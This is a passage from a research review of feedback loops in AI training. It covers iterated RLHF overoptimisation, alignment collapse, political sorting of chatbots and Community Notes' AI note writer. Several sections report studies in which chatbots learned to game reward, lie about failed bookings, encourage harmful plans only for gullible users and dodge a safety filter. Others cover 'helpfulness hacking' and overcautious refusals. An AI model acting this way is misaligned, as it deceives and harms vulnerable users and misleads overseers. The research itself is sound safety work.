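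Gold-model experiments can therefore measure errors that arise in fitting the reward model to the ratings, but not systematic bias in the ratings themselves.

### Four rounds of retraining

The obvious remedy for overoptimisation is to keep collecting ratings. If a reward model scores some odd kind of answer too highly, training makes that kind of answer common. Raters then mark it down, and the next reward model gives it a lower score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds.

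In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the language model had 410 million. The penalty for diverging from the reference model was too small (β = 0.0001) to do much to prevent overoptimisation. The researchers ran nearly every version with eight different random seeds, and varied what carried over from one round to the next.

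| What carries over | Options tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The latest round's; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Keeping everything worked best |
| Reward models | The latest; the average or the lowest of all the models' scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
| The language model's starting point | The original model; the latest model; a blend | The original model was the most reliable |

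In the first round, the gold score fell sharply and became negative once the language model had moved far from the original. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at the same distances under all three ways of handling the ratings, provided that each round restarted from the original model.

Part of the improvement came from having more data, since a developer who keeps every comparison has four times as many by the fourth round. But the versions that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than in the first round. Their amount of data had not grown, so the benefit must have come from rating the kinds of answers the language model had since learned to produce.

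The starting point mattered because a language model could be permanently damaged. When each round continued from the latest model, the model overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its responses had lost much of their variety, which left later training with few alternatives to reinforce. With the blended starting point, performance improved steadily on average, but the worst-affected runs still didn't recover. Restarting from the original model avoids the problem because only the ratings carry over. However, it also discards what the language model learned in earlier rounds, which Wolf and colleagues acknowledge limits how far it can improve.

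With larger reward models (160 million parameters instead of 70 million), taking the average or the lowest of several models' scores came close to the results of keeping all the ratings. The blended starting point also did better, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might catch up with restarting with more rounds.

Some error persisted under every design. The gains became small after three rounds, and after four the reward model still slightly overrated the language model's outputs. Part of the problem was also not visible in the average scores. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions, the reward model's scores diverged from the gold model's again in every round once the language model had changed enough.

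Four rounds are too few to show whether the loop converges. Wolf and colleagues note that the convergence guarantee from performative prediction generally doesn't apply, because a slightly different reward model can lead to very different outputs.

The experiment may also slightly overstate the benefit of retraining. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Wolf and colleagues used different models, but their first round had only 1,000 comparisons, which probably left unusually large errors for later rounds to correct.

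### Alignment collapse

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, by Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, gives a more pessimistic account of the same kind of loop. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed while the language model improves against it. In a loop it isn't fixed, because the language model's outputs become the next reward model's training data. The paper works out what the language model would maximise if training took this influence into account. For an answer y, it is

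effective reward = r(y) + g · I(y).

The first term, r(y), is the answer's current score. I(y) is a list of how much each weight in the reward model would shift if developers added y to its training data, and g is a list of how much the average score of the language model's outputs depends on each weight. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the second term, which is the effect y would have on the average score of the outputs through the next reward model. Ordinary training leaves out this second term.

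Gauthier and colleagues argue that putting the term back discourages manipulation of the reward model, because somebody will rate the answer. If the reward model overrates an answer y, training it on y with an honest rating lowers the scores of y and similar answers, so the term is negative and discourages y. If the reward model underrates y, the term encourages it. But an overrated answer could still earn a bonus if marking it down happened to raise the scores of the language model's other outputs. The remedy they test, foresighted policy optimization, largely avoids this problem by using a simplified term that counts only an answer's effect on its own score.

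Without the term, the language model can move from one flaw to another. Suppose people would give a plain, correct answer 2 points, an answer padded with needless caveats 1.5 and an answer with invented references 1. The first reward model was trained on few answers with invented references and gives them 3, so the language model learns to invent references. Raters now see many such answers and mark them down, and the second reward model gives them 1. But the raters have still seen few padded answers, and the second reward model happens to give those 2.5, so the language model learns to pad its answers instead.

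The raters mark that down too. If developers train the third reward model only on the latest answers, almost none of which contain invented references, its score for invented references may drift back up to 3. The third round then repeats the first. Every rating is honest and every error is corrected, but each correction comes after the language model has changed its answers, and the model never settles on the plain answer.

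Gauthier and colleagues describe feedback in such a loop as reinforcing the reward model's errors, but their step-by-step account is closer to this example, in which retraining corrects each error and the language model then finds another. This difference matters for the remedy, because the reward model will eventually run out of errors if it retains old corrections, but may not if it loses them.

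Their simulations support this reading. In one, an output is a point in a ten-dimensional space, and its true quality depends on its distance from a single best point. Ordinary training first approached that point and then drifted away. The reward model, a small network with two layers of 32 units, learned from the latest 50 ratings, and each of the 4,000 rounds added five new ones. Enlarging the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the drift. Keeping the latest 500 ratings did not reliably prevent it, but keeping every rating brought ordinary training close to the best point, even with the small network.

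### Testing the remedy on a language model

The researchers also tried their remedy on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight short answers to a prompt, a reward model helped pick one, and the language model learned to imitate it. A frozen copy of Llama stood in for people by favoring whichever answer had the more predictable wording. This is a poor substitute for human judgment, even compared with others used in the field.

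Afterwards a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The model trained with the full correction won 440 comparisons against the one trained the ordinary way, lost 256 and tied 121, so it won 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

However, unlike ordinary training, this version required the stand-in to judge every candidate answer to calculate the correction. In a real product, developers would have to ask people to judge all eight answers, and could then simply choose the one people liked best.

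A second version needs no extra judgments. It estimates the reward model's current errors from how its scores changed at the last update, assuming that a score that has just fallen was too high. The estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time. This version won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, so it won 55% of those with a winner. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test, which also checks for deterioration, would give 0.057, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

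The method needs some extra calculation for each candidate answer, but the whole language-model experiment took only about ten hours on a laptop. The researchers trained only the last layer of the reward model, and the calculation would be greater if they trained the whole model. The full correction sometimes made the language model overcautious. It declined to say how much of their brains people use, or which common vaccines permanently change a person's DNA (none do). Scores on a general-knowledge test stayed at about 49% for all three models.

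The derivation also assumes that the reward model's training error curves upwards everywhere and has a single minimum. This assumption failed at all 81 points the researchers checked in the ten-dimensional simulation, although the simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the more exact one. The language-model experiment used only one random seed. It also compared the trained models only with each other, so it doesn't show that ordinary training made Llama worse than it was at the start.

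### Simulated users who reward bad advice

The stand-in raters in these experiments mark down a bad answer once they see it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users reward answers that harm them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on ratings from simulated users. Language models played the users and scored each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

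When all the users were willing to reward bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. If a booking system failed, the chatbot told users that their booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about one. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. It also encouraged users to drink, gamble or steal when they wanted it to.

Few real people would reward all of this, so the researchers then made only some of the users susceptible. In conversations modelled on therapy, user profiles described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

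A share as small as 2% is enough because the chatbot can behave differently with different users, so it could satisfy that 2% without losing any approval from the other 98%. In the proofs about picking outputs, by contrast, all users draw on the same mix of outputs, so a hostile minority has to outweigh the majority. Selecting extreme ratings may also have helped, because a small group that gives very high scores can supply far more than 2% of the positive examples.

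The cue doesn't have to be related to gullibility. In another run, half of the users were susceptible, and their profiles differed from the rest only in favourite colour. The chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red. When the profiles were identical and the chatbot could judge users only from a short conversation, it made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

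This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. If 2% of users are susceptible, the overall rate of harmful replies would rise by only two percentage points even if every reply to them became harmful. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language were even worse at detecting the harm, because their questions contain none of the cues. At that proportion of susceptible users, the trained model scored no differently from the original on these tests.

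Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the data, but it improved the test scores, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

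The behaviour also appeared in three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, so it wasn't specific to Llama. But no real users took part, and the researchers designed some situations to reward bad behaviour, such as one with a booking tool that always failed. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce this kind of targeting, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The same ability could also be useful, because a chatbot that recognises a minority with unusual but harmless tastes can serve it without imposing those tastes on everyone else, which a single shared ranking of answers can't do.

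*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from a few ordinary users can cause a model to spread false information to everyone who uses it.

### When new ratings correct an error

The experiments of Wolf and Gauthier largely agree about when retraining on fresh outputs works, despite their seemingly conflicting results. Wolf and colleagues' most successful loop kept every rating and restarted the language model each round. The loop failed when they stopped restarting the model. Gauthier and colleagues' simulation collapsed when it kept only recent ratings, used a small reward model and never restarted the language model. It nearly succeeded when they kept every rating. Retraining can correct a reward model's errors if the reward model is large enough to represent the corrections, developers keep earlier corrections, and the language model can still return to better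 answers.

None of this would have helped in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Their chatbot received fresh ratings on its latest replies in every round, and its behaviour got worse because the ratings rewarded bad replies. A larger reward model would only have predicted those ratings more accurately. Foresighted policy optimization would have the same limitation, since it corrects scores towards the ratings people will give, whether or not those ratings reflect their interests.

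Raters can also strengthen a bias they dislike. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to give two kinds of answers to certain questions: good ones that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for people, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But the rankings favoured answers with "AI" because those were the good ones, and RLHF raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. Human raters in a survey made the same pattern of choices.

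This happens because a comparison records which answer was preferred but not why. The same method amplified sexist claims, promotion of particular brands and statements about self-preservation, in each case because the model had learned to put them in its better answers. When Hahm and colleagues mixed the tainted comparisons into an ordinary dataset, a 5% share was enough to produce an effect of similar size.

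They then retrained the model repeatedly, much as Wolf and colleagues recommend, keeping all the ratings and restarting from the initial model each time. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth, and retraining largely suppressed it only in the fifth. By then nearly all the new answers contained "AI", whether they won or lost, so the new comparisons no longer favoured it. The quality of the answers also improved more slowly in that round.

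In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gains had nearly levelled off after three rounds, so that would be a natural point to stop. In this experiment, a developer who stopped then would have released a model with its bias close to full strength. The two experiments used different models, so the number of rounds may not carry over, but when measured quality levels off, retraining may not have finished removing a bias.

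Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between the bias and quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. When they made the two kinds of answers equally good, the bias didn't grow. Developers who suspect a particular bias can therefore ask raters to compare answers of equal quality that differ only in that respect. Finding a bias that nobody suspects is harder. The researchers' detection method looks for answers that fall into two distinct groups with different scores, and it flagged 56% of the prompts that had nothing wrong with them.

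## Experiments with politically separate audiences

The experiments so far gave each model a single pool of raters. In practice, people choose between several chatbots, and if liberals mostly use one and conservatives another, each company collects ratings from a different community. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) examine whether this could make the models diverge politically.

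Such a loop requires that users choose models partly by politics, that feedback moves each model towards its own users on more than the exact questions they rated, and that the resulting differences are noticeable enough to guide later choices. If all three conditions hold, each round of sorting strengthens the next, in what Törnberg and colleagues call a "centrifugal alignment spiral". A model in such a spiral may follow its own users' preferences closely. But if it is supposed to serve the whole country, its feedback has a severe participation bias, which grows as people who disagree with the model leave.

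### Whether people choose models by politics

The evidence for the first link comes from a companion experiment by Heseltine and four co-authors, in which 1,884 participants in the United States judged outputs from four AI systems. They later chose between the systems while being paid for accuracy. Some saw brand names and others saw neutral labels.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Anthropic's Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points in the first task and widened to 19.9 points in the later one, even though that task was paid.

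In 71% of cases, people also returned to a model they had previously preferred, while random choice among four models would give 25%. Törnberg and colleagues' estimates from the experiment imply a return rate of about 77% with brand names and 65% without them, so familiarity with a brand explains only part of the loyalty.

### Training copies of a model on opposite audiences

For the second link, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, one on feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on feedback from an audience with the reverse split. The raters were synthetic, with preferences taken from OpinionQA, a dataset built from Pew Research Center surveys, which records how many Democrats and Republicans chose each answer.

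The training used the 500 questions on which the parties differed most. The original model wrote eight responses to each, and 50 synthetic users each contributed one comparison. A synthetic Democrat preferred the response with the most support among Democrats and rejected the one with the least, and a synthetic Republican did the same based on support among Republicans. The researchers then trained both copies by direct preference optimization, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model.

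This design exaggerates the difference between the audiences because the 90–10 split is deliberately extreme and the synthetic users never disagree with their own party. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans favour answer A over answer B. If the synthetic users reflected those percentages, a 90% Democratic audience would choose A 58% of the time and a 90% Republican audience would choose it 42% of the time, a gap of 16 points. In the experiment, every synthetic Democrat chooses A and every synthetic Republican chooses B, so the figures are 90% and 10%, a gap of 80 points.

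The researchers gave the copies 160 new questions on which partisans differed widely, with no information about the user. They repeated the whole procedure five times for each of three model families. On average, the two copies gave different answers to 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12.1% for Mistral-7B and 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B.

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because two training runs on the same audience would also produce slightly different models, and the main experiment did not measure that variation. The direction of the differences is better evidence. In all five runs for every family, the copy trained by mostly Democratic users gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats relative to Republicans. If the direction were random, all five runs would favor Democrats in this way one time in 32 for a given family.

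The average shift was modest. The researchers score each answer by its support among Democrats minus its support among Republicans. In the runs they used to set up their later simulation, the average scores of the two copies, trained at the same strength, differed by about 2 to 4.5 percentage points. Many of the changed answers must therefore have been about as partisan as the ones they replaced, or have moved in the unexpected direction.

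With weaker training (one pass through the data instead of two, and a third of the learning rate), the copies differed on only 3.1% of the questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. A company's training settings could therefore determine whether a divided audience has a visible effect.

### Subjects that nobody rated

Feedback on taxes is more of a concern if it also changes a model's answers on other subjects. To test for this, Törnberg and colleagues divided the questions into foreign policy, government and media, economic policy, and culture and immigration. They left one subject out of the training at a time and tested the copies on that subject.

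Qwen's copies still differed on 39.8% of the questions, or 33.7% with another wording of the instructions. They also kept most of the political direction of the difference, about two thirds with one wording and more than four fifths with the other. Mistral showed a consistent political shift mainly on economic questions, and the direction of GPT-OSS's shift varied with the subject and the wording. Some subjects had few test questions (foreign policy had only eight), so the results for individual subjects are rough.

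Correlations between the survey answers may explain the result for Qwen. In the United States, a person's view on one issue helps to predict their view on others, and a language model is trained on a great deal of text in which the same views appear together. Training it towards one party's position on guns may therefore move it towards that party's position on immigration. Such links make sorting more powerful, because users can influence the model's answers on a subject without rating any answers about it.

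### Pooling the feedback

If feedback from separate audiences makes models diverge, developers can mix the audiences' feedback before training. The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a smaller model, by replacing part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
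| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The last row also provides a rough control, which the main experiment lacked. Both copies in that row learned from the same population, so the remaining 3.8% difference is a rough estimate of how much two copies differ by chance. The separate audiences therefore caused most of the 31.9% difference, at least for this model.

The copies may also diverge under less extreme sorting. If the population is evenly split between the parties, 75% pooling gives each copy roughly a 60–40 audience, and at that level the copies in the table still differed on 10% of the questions.

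A second test kept the audiences separate and increased the number of synthetic users per question from 10 to 20 to 50. The share of different answers rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9%, although the extra users only repeated the same opinions. This trend is less certain than the effect of pooling because the researchers ran each condition once. Both tests included a condition with 20 users and no pooling, which produced 31.9% in the first test and 26.9% in the second. Chance alone can produce a difference of about five points, nearly as large as each increase in the second test.

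### When small differences grow

None of these experiments ran the whole feedback loop, because each model was trained only once and nobody then chose between the copies. Törnberg and colleagues therefore simulated the loop with 5,000 users and four models over 100 rounds.

Every user has a fixed position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Half of them belong to a group centred on −0.4 and half to one centred on 0.4. The models start near zero, with small random differences. In each round, a user chooses a model with a probability proportional to

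e^(−α × distance between the user and the model).

A larger α means that politics matters more to the choice. Each model then moves according to

new position = old position + η × (average feedback − old position) − λ × old position.

Here η is how strongly the model responds to its users, and λ is how strongly the developers pull it back to a shared neutral point. In the main simulations, η is 0.05, which is within the range that the fine-tuning results suggest, and λ is 0.01.

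The value of α has to come from the choice experiment, which doesn't measure it directly. The same gap could mean that people care a lot about a slight political difference or a little about a large one. If two models lie at equal distances d on either side of the centre, and the parties' choices differ by a gap g, then

α = ln((1 + g) / (1 − g)) / (2d).

For the 19.9-point gap, α is 4.03 if d is 0.05 and 2.02 if d is 0.10. For the 10.3-point gap, α is 2.07 if d is 0.05 and 1.03 if d is 0.10. The researchers assumed both values of d because nobody has measured how far apart people perceive the models to be.

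The outcome depends on the assumed value of α. Suppose the four models' positions average zero and one of them is at 0.1. With α at 4.03, its users have an average position of about 0.17, which is further right than the model, so their feedback pulls it outwards. With α at 2.02, its users average only about 0.08, so their feedback pulls it back towards the centre.

While differences are small, the equations imply that they grow if

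0.41 × α > 1 + λ / η,

where 0.41 is the average user's distance from the centre. At the main settings, α has to exceed about 2.9. Only one of the four values from the choice experiment does so, and the main simulations use 4.0, which is close to it. At 4.03, differences grow by about 2% per round, and at 2.02 they shrink by about 2%. Törnberg and colleagues likewise report plausible scenarios on both sides of the transition, and they describe 4.0 as near the upper end of their range.

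Loyalty to a model makes growth easier. If people return to their previous model as often as they did in the experiment, the α required by the equations falls to about 1.8, because a slight political preference builds up over many choices. Three of the four values are then high enough. But some people return to a model because its politics suit them, so adding loyalty to the simulation partly counts the same preference twice.

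When the spiral occurs, a model's final political position depends heavily on its starting position (correlation 0.974), much as in the proofs about changing preferences. A small accident at launch could therefore leave a company with a left-wing or right-wing product.

To check the cause, the researchers had the simulation assign users' feedback to models at random, while users chose models by the same rule as before. The differences between models largely disappeared, even though the feedback contained the same opinions. Giving every model the same pooled feedback had a similar effect. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 also dampened the spiral, as the formula predicts, because the spiral would then require α to exceed about 4.9.

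The simulated users choose only by politics and habit. Real people also choose by price, quality and what their employer provides, all of which mix the audiences. It's also unclear how long 100 rounds would take, because each round represents an update of unspecified size, not a product release.

### Released models and their users

By late 2026, some released models differed sharply in at least one test. In October, the research group Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 to name one candidate in each of 479 American elections, three times each. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that when the models named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97.4% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 91.7% of the time. GPT refused 313 of its 1,437 requests, and Grok refused 375.

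A model that leans slightly towards one party may name that party's candidate every time it is forced to choose, so a slight lean can look like near-unanimity. The result also depended on the setting. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three requests in 441 of the 479 elections. The test used the developer interface, and the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. OpenAI made this point in a reply quoted in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026). Convovo's leader, Tapan Parikh, answered that simple tricks made the apps give largely the same recommendations.

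The difference looks smaller in ordinary conversation. beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* quotes an analysis in which Grok nudged people towards the centre-right on average, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. All four moved people away from extreme positions. Models that diverged because they served increasingly partisan audiences would be expected to move their most partisan users towards the extremes.

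These tests also do not show that user feedback caused the differences. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans who compared the major models released by late summer 2025 judged Grok's answers the most left-wing. If Grok has since moved right, feedback from its users may have caused the shift, but its owner could have produced the same change with new instructions or different training data. Telling these explanations apart would require the company's records of what feedback it used.

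*@Grok Is This True?* provides more direct evidence that the audiences differ. Among people who asked AI accounts on X to check posts, those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity, a rival service, were more likely to be Democrats. In the paper's survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Republicans and Democrats also reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but not to Perplexity's.

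The third link, from a model's political behaviour to later choices, is the least tested. Törnberg and colleagues did not ask people to choose between the copies they had trained, but they suggest doing so without telling people which copy is which. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related experiment in which people could choose a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot. The left-leaning one was chosen by 88.8% of liberals, 75.4% of moderates and 35.8% of conservatives. The 53-point gap between liberals and conservatives shows that users can divide sharply along political lines when a chatbot's slant is plain. However, those chatbots were designed to be slanted, and feedback might produce differences too subtle for most users to notice.

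People may also prefer a model that doesn't take their side. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* describes a study by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer in which Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both liked neutral answers most. If people chose models on that basis, a company would lose users by moving towards its audience's politics, and the spiral would slow. But the essay also cites research in which people preferred chatbots that shared their views. They may therefore approve of neutrality when they compare answers and still return to the chatbot that agrees with them.

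Current usage limits how far political sorting could have gone. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) surveyed American adults in February 2026 and found that 44% had ever used ChatGPT, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Grok and Claude, which attracted different parties in the choice experiment, therefore have fairly few users, while far more people use the same product, ChatGPT. Politics is also a minor use of chatbots so far. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% of adults use them for election information.

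### One model that answers each party differently

A company with a politically mixed audience could instead keep one model that adapts to each user. Users would then not need to leave for a product that better suits their politics, but Democrats and Republicans would still get different answers.

Törnberg and colleagues trained each model on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, with every comparison labelled with the user's party. Afterwards, changing the stated party changed Mistral's answers to about 19% to 24% of new questions, but Qwen's to only 3% to 4%. GPT-OSS's results depended on the wording of the instructions. When trained for a single audience, Mistral had changed least and Qwen most, which might mean that models that adapt to individuals need to change less overall. This interpretation is tentative because there was only one run per model.

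Released models already adapt in this way to some extent. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that a user's stated ideology affected answers more than any other biographical detail, in every model it analysed. Most people don't state their ideology, but a chatbot may infer it from earlier conversations.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) measured how ChatGPT's memory of past conversations affected the political slant of its answers, using 160 people's own accounts in the last days before the 2026 US midterm elections. Each account received the same questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers' slant without knowing which had used memory. Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions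 about how to vote gave outright voting advice. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, which users would find hard to notice.

The effect is small, but the comparison may understate it because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The comparison also measures how the model adapts during use, not what it learned from ratings.

Personalisation makes political differences harder to measure. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) shows that standard questionnaires partly measure how a model adapts its answers to the person it infers is asking. A model can therefore look left-wing in a test because it presumes the researcher is left-wing and answers accordingly. Auditors who ask one set of questions from one account could miss most of the political differences between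 the answers that users receive.

### Whose preferences a common pool would follow

Pooling was the most effective remedy in the experiments, but someone has to decide whose feedback goes into the pool. If the companies behind ChatGPT, Grok and Claude pooled their American users' ratings, and users of all three products rated equally often, about three quarters of the ratings would come from ChatGPT, by Pew's figures. Market share would then determine the common target, which Törnberg and colleagues warn against. Weighting the ratings to match the population would prevent this, but someone would still have to choose how to combine opposing views and when to protect a minority's views.

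A common target also serves many people less well. In the simulation, pooled feedback brings all the models close to zero, but only about 9% of users are within 0.1 of zero, and the average user is 0.41 away. Two models at −0.4 and 0.4 would cut the average distance to about 0.2 if everyone used the closer one. Separation can give people answers nearer to their own views, but it also reduces what the two sides have in common.

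Some people would accept that exchange. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes Hall's argument that politically different models lower the stakes, because people have a choice and no single company dictates values to everyone. Hall also asks whether it is good for people to choose an AI that only tells them what they already believe. The simulation can't be used to test this, because its users never change their minds and it leaves out the accuracy of models.

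If society wants a common target, no single company can create it. A company can balance the ratings it receives, but those come from people who have already chosen its product. Törnberg and colleagues propose shared reference data, common tests and independent audits, and suggest that governments might help set them up. Companies have reason to resist, because their ratings are commercially valuable and a model that suits existing users helps retain those users.

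## Community Notes as a working feedback loop

Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, already pools feedback from people with opposing politics, and its scoring rule stops the larger side from simply outvoting the smaller. Volunteer contributors write short notes that correct a post or add context. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and notes that do well enough are shown to everyone beneath the post. Since September 2025, X has also accepted notes from AI systems. It trains its own AI writer on the ratings, so contributors now influence what the AI writes as well as which notes readers see.

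Outsiders can study this loop more closely than most, because X publishes both the scoring code and the data behind it.

### How bridging scores a note

Community Notes ranks notes by the approval they get from people who usually disagree, a method called bridging. Its designers chose this over a simple vote count, which would favour whichever side had more raters and would be easy to game if the code were public. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, Jay Baxter, who helped design the system, mentions resistance to manipulation as one reason for rejecting a simple count.

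The software counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. It then fits a formula to all the ratings, which Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give in this form:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The software fits the numbers that best reproduce the recorded ratings, without using labels for who is on the left or the right. Raters who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint values, and in practice these values line up with politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) treats negative values as left-leaning and positive values as right-leaning.

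When one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the viewpoint term accounts for the difference. Only the remaining approval goes into the note's helpfulness score, which is roughly how a rater in the middle would rate the note. X's published rules set the main threshold for display at 0.40 and add some further conditions.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.30, all raters are equally lenient, and each has a viewpoint of either −0.5 or 0.5. Two notes might then compare as follows:

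| | Partisan note | Broadly accepted note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the left | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average rating from the right | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Note's helpfulness score | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Displayed at a threshold of 0.40 | No | Yes |

If 90 of 100 raters leaned left, the partisan note would have the higher average rating (0.82 against 0.79) and would rank first by a simple count, but its helpfulness score would still be 0.20.

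The real calculation also pulls every score towards zero by a fixed penalty, which most affects notes with few ratings. If the penalty were equivalent to five ratings, for example, a note that would otherwise score 0.50 would get 0.33 after 10 ratings, 0.40 after 20 and 0.45 after 50. A good note that few people rate may therefore never appear.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

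Li, De and colleagues proposed using the ratings to train AI note writers, and called the method reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). Three of the nine authors, Brad Miller, Keith Coleman and Jay Baxter, worked on Community Notes at X, and the others were at universities.

In RLCF, the reward model would predict how several kinds of contributors would rate a draft note, instead of what a typical rater would choose. The developers would put those predicted ratings into the bridging formula and use the resulting helpfulness score as the reward. If the two notes in the table were drafts, the AI would get a reward of 0.20 for the partisan one and 0.45 for the other, no matter how many of the contributors leaned left.

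Li and colleagues list four risks:

- An AI that maximises helpfulness scores may learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. The paper calls this "helpfulness hacking".
- Human writers may lose interest if AI notes dominate.
- AI notes may converge on one bland, inoffensive style.
- AI writers may produce more notes than volunteers can rate.

They expect a simple version of RLCF to lead directly to the third problem, much as the proofs about fixed preferences predict a loss of variety. They suggest also rewarding notes for a new style or line of research. This would not reduce the first risk, since a false note can be original, so they also suggest having one AI criticise a note and another defend it, so that raters see possible flaws before they vote.

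### What the ratings control now

X has since built much of this. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the Community Writer, X's own AI note writer, as it worked in June 2026. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so this is the operator's account of its own product. Past ratings affect nearly every stage of the Community Writer:

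| Component | How it uses ratings |
|---|---|
| Notable Post Model | Learns which posts are likely to end up with a displayed note, and skips many of the others |
| CN Grok | A version of the Grok language model with extra training on what contributors found helpful |
| Helpfulness Rejector | Predicts whether a draft will earn display, and discards weak drafts |
| Recent Context Rejector | Compares a draft with the writer's last 100 successes and last 100 failures |
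| Deletion Model | Withdraws a submitted note if early ratings suggest it will fail |

CN Grok comes closest to RLCF, but Miller and colleagues don't say what reward they used to train it. It may have learned from predicted bridging scores or from examples of successful notes.

The filters, which are models that imitate contributors' earlier decisions, discard about four fifths of the drafts before any contributor sees them, though contributors still decide which submitted notes appear. Over four weeks, the Community Writer drafted notes for about 195,500 posts from the four main lists of candidates, counting a post again if it came up in another list. It submitted notes on about 37,600 posts, and its notes were displayed on about 3,500 of those.

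The Deletion Model checks for new ratings every minute and can withdraw a note after only three ratings if its confidence is high enough. This saves volunteers' time, and the model can detect whether the early ratings come from one side or both. Withdrawing notes this early also gives a lot of influence to the first few people who happen to rate them.

Ratings also determine how much each AI writer may publish. A writer's hit rate is the number of its notes rated helpful overall minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes. A writer with a 10% hit rate may publish 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% hit rate may publish 500, so doubling the rate from 10% to 20% can raise a writer's net successes from 5 a day to 100. Human writers have no such quota. Their average hit rate on notes with enough ratings is about 1.4%, which would limit an AI writer to five notes a day.

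X tried an even shorter feedback loop in February 2026, when it introduced Collaborative Notes. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, Grok drafts a note on request and then revises it as contributors rate it and suggest changes.

### Who writes the notes

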